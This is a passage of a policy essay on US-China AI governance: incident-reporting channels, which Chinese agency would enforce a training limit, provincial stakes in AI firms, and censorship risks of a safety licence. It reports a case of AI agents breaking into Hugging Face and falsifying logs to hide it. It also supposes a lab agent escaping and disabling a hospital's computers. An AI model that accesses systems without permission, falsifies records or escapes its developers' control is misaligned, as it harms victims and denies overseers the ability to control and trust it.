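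Xi's request is weak evidence that China is more willing than the United States to accept a limit, because it named no limit and he risked little by making it while Trump was ruling out global regulation. China has also asked for more than a bilateral deal. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) repeats the foreign ministry's position that the United Nations should be the main channel for AI governance, and a UN agreement would need many more countries to consent. Trump's statement still matters for Chinese enforcement, because Beijing is unlikely to restrict its own laboratories while American ones remain free to continue.

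### Incident reporting as an early test

Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that before the two governments could warn each other about AI accidents, each would need domestic rules requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments could then agree on how serious an incident had to be before one notified the other. Triolo also expects that they would need technical staff to handle this.

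He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent getting into websites or other internet resources without permission. VOA cites a case in which this has already happened, when nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide what they had done.

If an agent under test at a Shanghai laboratory escaped and disabled computers at a hospital in Ohio, the laboratory's engineers would have to notice, connect the damage with their agent and tell somebody. China's rule that cybersecurity incidents be reported within four hours might not apply, because the laboratory's own systems were unharmed and the victim was abroad. The provincial cyberspace office would presumably pass any report it received to the CAC in Beijing. Somebody would then have to decide whether to alert Washington, and the Chinese side of the dialogue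 is run by He Lifeng and the trade negotiators.

A clear reporting duty would remove much of this uncertainty by specifying which companies must report what, to whom and how fast. Experts disagree about what to include. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson also counts deliberate attacks and unexpected behaviour during research, so only her definition would clearly cover an agent that tried to escape and failed.

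Incident reporting is a good early test because it costs companies much less than a limit on training, and both governments have asked for it. Outsiders can also check part of it. In the example, the hospital would discover the break-in itself, so American officials could compare the hospital's account with Beijing's, much as air-monitoring stations provided outside evidence of CFC-11. This check would not work for an incident that stayed inside a Chinese laboratory.

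If China could not create even this duty to report accidents, it would be hard to believe that it was ready to enforce a limit. Creating the duty would be weaker evidence that it was ready, because a laboratory that reports an accident can go back to work the next day, while a training limit could make it fall behind its competitors. Triolo adds that the channel's survival in a crisis would depend on how well the two sides protected sensitive information. A Chinese official who reported a flaw in a model would be telling a rival government how to exploit it.

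### Why the relationship may not go much further

Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of September may already be close to the most the US-China relationship can support. He argues that the United States leads in AI, but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In his view, a limit would either freeze both countries where they are, leaving China behind, or let China catch up, ending the US lead. McGuire still sees some value in talks, which could help each government understand the dangers and build some confidence.

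Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen support this reading. He said American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Two days before Trump arrived in China, the Commerce Department had restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. George Chen, a consultant who attended the APEC business summit, said in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) that progress would be much easier on farm trade than on AI or chip controls.

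China also has reasons to keep its relationship with the United States calm. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* reports that, on 24 November, Beijing extended its pause on restricting exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, despite the new chip rules. Xi is preparing for a party congress in 2027 and would benefit from stability abroad, so he might keep a modest AI agreement that he would otherwise abandon.

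The same two officials lead the AI talks and the parallel trade talks, so a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt the AI talks. The trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* also quotes the economist Guo Shan, who thinks Trump has less room to deliver on his promises since the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November.

McGuire's argument and Singer and Sheehan's lead to different expectations if China catches up. McGuire treats Chinese hopes of catching up as an obstacle, while Singer and Sheehan suggest that a more confident Beijing would find it easier to put control before growth. Both could be right, since China might regulate its laboratories more strictly and still refuse to let another country inspect them.

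A shared danger could change the calculation more than parity would. McGuire assumes that each country gains by moving ahead. If leaders in Beijing believed that a kind of model might escape its developers' control, they would have a reason to stop Chinese laboratories from building it, whatever the Americans did. Such a rule might start with systems that rewrite their own goals, which Gao treats as an exception.

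China might also ask for something in return, as it did before it accepted the Montreal Protocol. The obvious request would be access to advanced chips, which Washington is restricting further. Selling China more chips would give inspectors more computing power to account for.

### What Chinese companies have promised

With no binding limit in place, Zhipu AI and 15 other companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to set thresholds for severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This is the closest a Chinese laboratory has come to accepting an international limit, but each company chooses its own thresholds and no government enforces them.

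In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed safety commitments drawn up by China's AI Industry Alliance. They promised to maintain safety teams, test their models for weaknesses, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support research on frontier safety. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025), Scott Singer found these promises similar to those of Western firms.

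The alliance works closely with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). The academy is the natural body to follow up on the promises and has technical staff who could do so. But it cannot fine a laboratory for skipping a test, and the ministry is responsible for helping the industry grow. A company that broke its promises would mainly risk embarrassment and a less friendly relationship with officials.

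Officials could still make the commitments more useful. For example, when a laboratory files a model, the CAC could ask to see the tests the laboratory had promised to carry out. That would make the promise close to a condition of launch. The CAC created the generative AI filing in the same informal way. The requirement would not cover a model the company kept for internal use.

### Which agency would be in charge

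For ozone, the environment agency headed a leading group that brought the ministries together. No equivalent group exists for an AI limit, and five bodies already control different parts of the industry:

| Body | What it can already use | Its main concern |
|---|---|---|
| CAC | Review of public AI services | Political content and order on the internet |
| MIIT | Telecoms licences, safety benchmark | A strong technology industry |
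| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research funding, rules for ethics committees | Scientific progress |
| MOFCOM | Technology export licences | Foreign trade |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Data-centre approvals and energy reviews, with local governments | Investment and growth |

The CAC is the most obvious candidate. It knows the leading laboratories, can keep their products offline, and serves as the office of a party commission that Xi chairs. It also stands to gain from a new licence, as the environment agency did from the ozone programme. Its main weakness is that it supervises the content models produce, while enforcing a training limit would require expertise in chips and data centres.

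The NDRC, the country's planning agency, has better information about data centres, and MIIT understands the industry. Neither has much to gain from a limit that slows AI development. The planning and chemical ministries had similar reasons for resisting the ozone treaty, but the environment agency had the State Council's backing and money to distribute.

An AI leading group would therefore need someone who could overrule ministries. A vice-premier such as He Lifeng could do that, and he already leads the talks with Washington. But he handles the economy and trade, so he would have to weigh the limit against the growth he is also supposed to deliver. Another senior official might give safety more weight but have less influence over the ministries that control investment and electricity.

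The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, links existing universities and research institutes and represents China among the world's AI safety institutes. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest describe it as a network that represents China abroad. Its members could supply the technical staff that Triolo thinks an incident channel needs. The association has no power to inspect a company or order one to stop, so a ministry would have to act on its experts' findings.

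A comprehensive AI law could settle who is in charge, and Free Press Journal reports that Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one. The law could also create the licence that the CAC has no authority to introduce. But if it only confirmed each ministry's existing powers, a laboratory could continue to train models without permission from any of them.

### Provinces that own a share of the industry

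Provincial and city governments would have to do some of the enforcement, and many of them have invested in the companies. In March 2025 Zhipu raised funds from state-backed investors in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu. Cities also compete to attract laboratories by offering subsidies and cheap computing. Local officials who reported a breach could damage an investment their superiors had approved.

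In the CFC-11 trade, local officers reportedly warned even small factories about inspections. An AI laboratory worth billions of yuan would have much better access to a mayor or provincial party secretary.

Beijing would find it easier to bypass provincial governments in AI because there are few leading laboratories. It could station its own inspectors at seven companies, as it did at the 16 plants that generated carbon tetrachloride. Local officials would matter more for the many firms that adapt open-weight models, and for data centres that a company splits among several provinces to stay below a reporting threshold.

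### Whether a safety licence would serve other purposes

Critics can reasonably object that a Chinese safety licence would become another means of censorship or industrial policy. There are good grounds for this objection in the existing filing, since political content comes first in the tests and subsidies go only to models that have passed. Officials could also use a limit on computing to protect favoured companies. For example, they could give Alibaba a large allowance and a new competitor almost none while keeping China within its national total.

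China phased out CFCs despite mixed motives. Refrigerator makers wanted exports and the environment agency wanted influence, and the treaty happened to serve both interests. Other governments could accept this because each tonne of CFC not produced benefits the atmosphere equally, whatever the reason.

How well this reply applies to AI depends on the kind of limit. With a cap on training FLOP, foreign inspectors could in principle compare the FLOP used with the cap, whatever Chinese officials' reasons for enforcing it. A limit on dangerous capabilities leaves officials more room for judgement, because they choose the tests, decide how hard testers should try to elicit those capabilities, and define a pass. Reviewers who care most about politics may fail a harmless model for discussing a forbidden subject and pass a dangerous one that avoids it. Reviewers who want a national champion to succeed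 may not test its models thoroughly.

Even if Beijing complied, there would also be the objection that the licence itself does harm. Foreign governments that asked China to license AI models, and praised it for doing so, would be supporting a process that also suppresses speech. They could reduce this problem by limiting the agreement to chips, training runs and specified tests, and by requesting the test results separately from the CAC's content review. Chinese officials could still censor the same model under their own rules, but they could not claim that the agreement required it.
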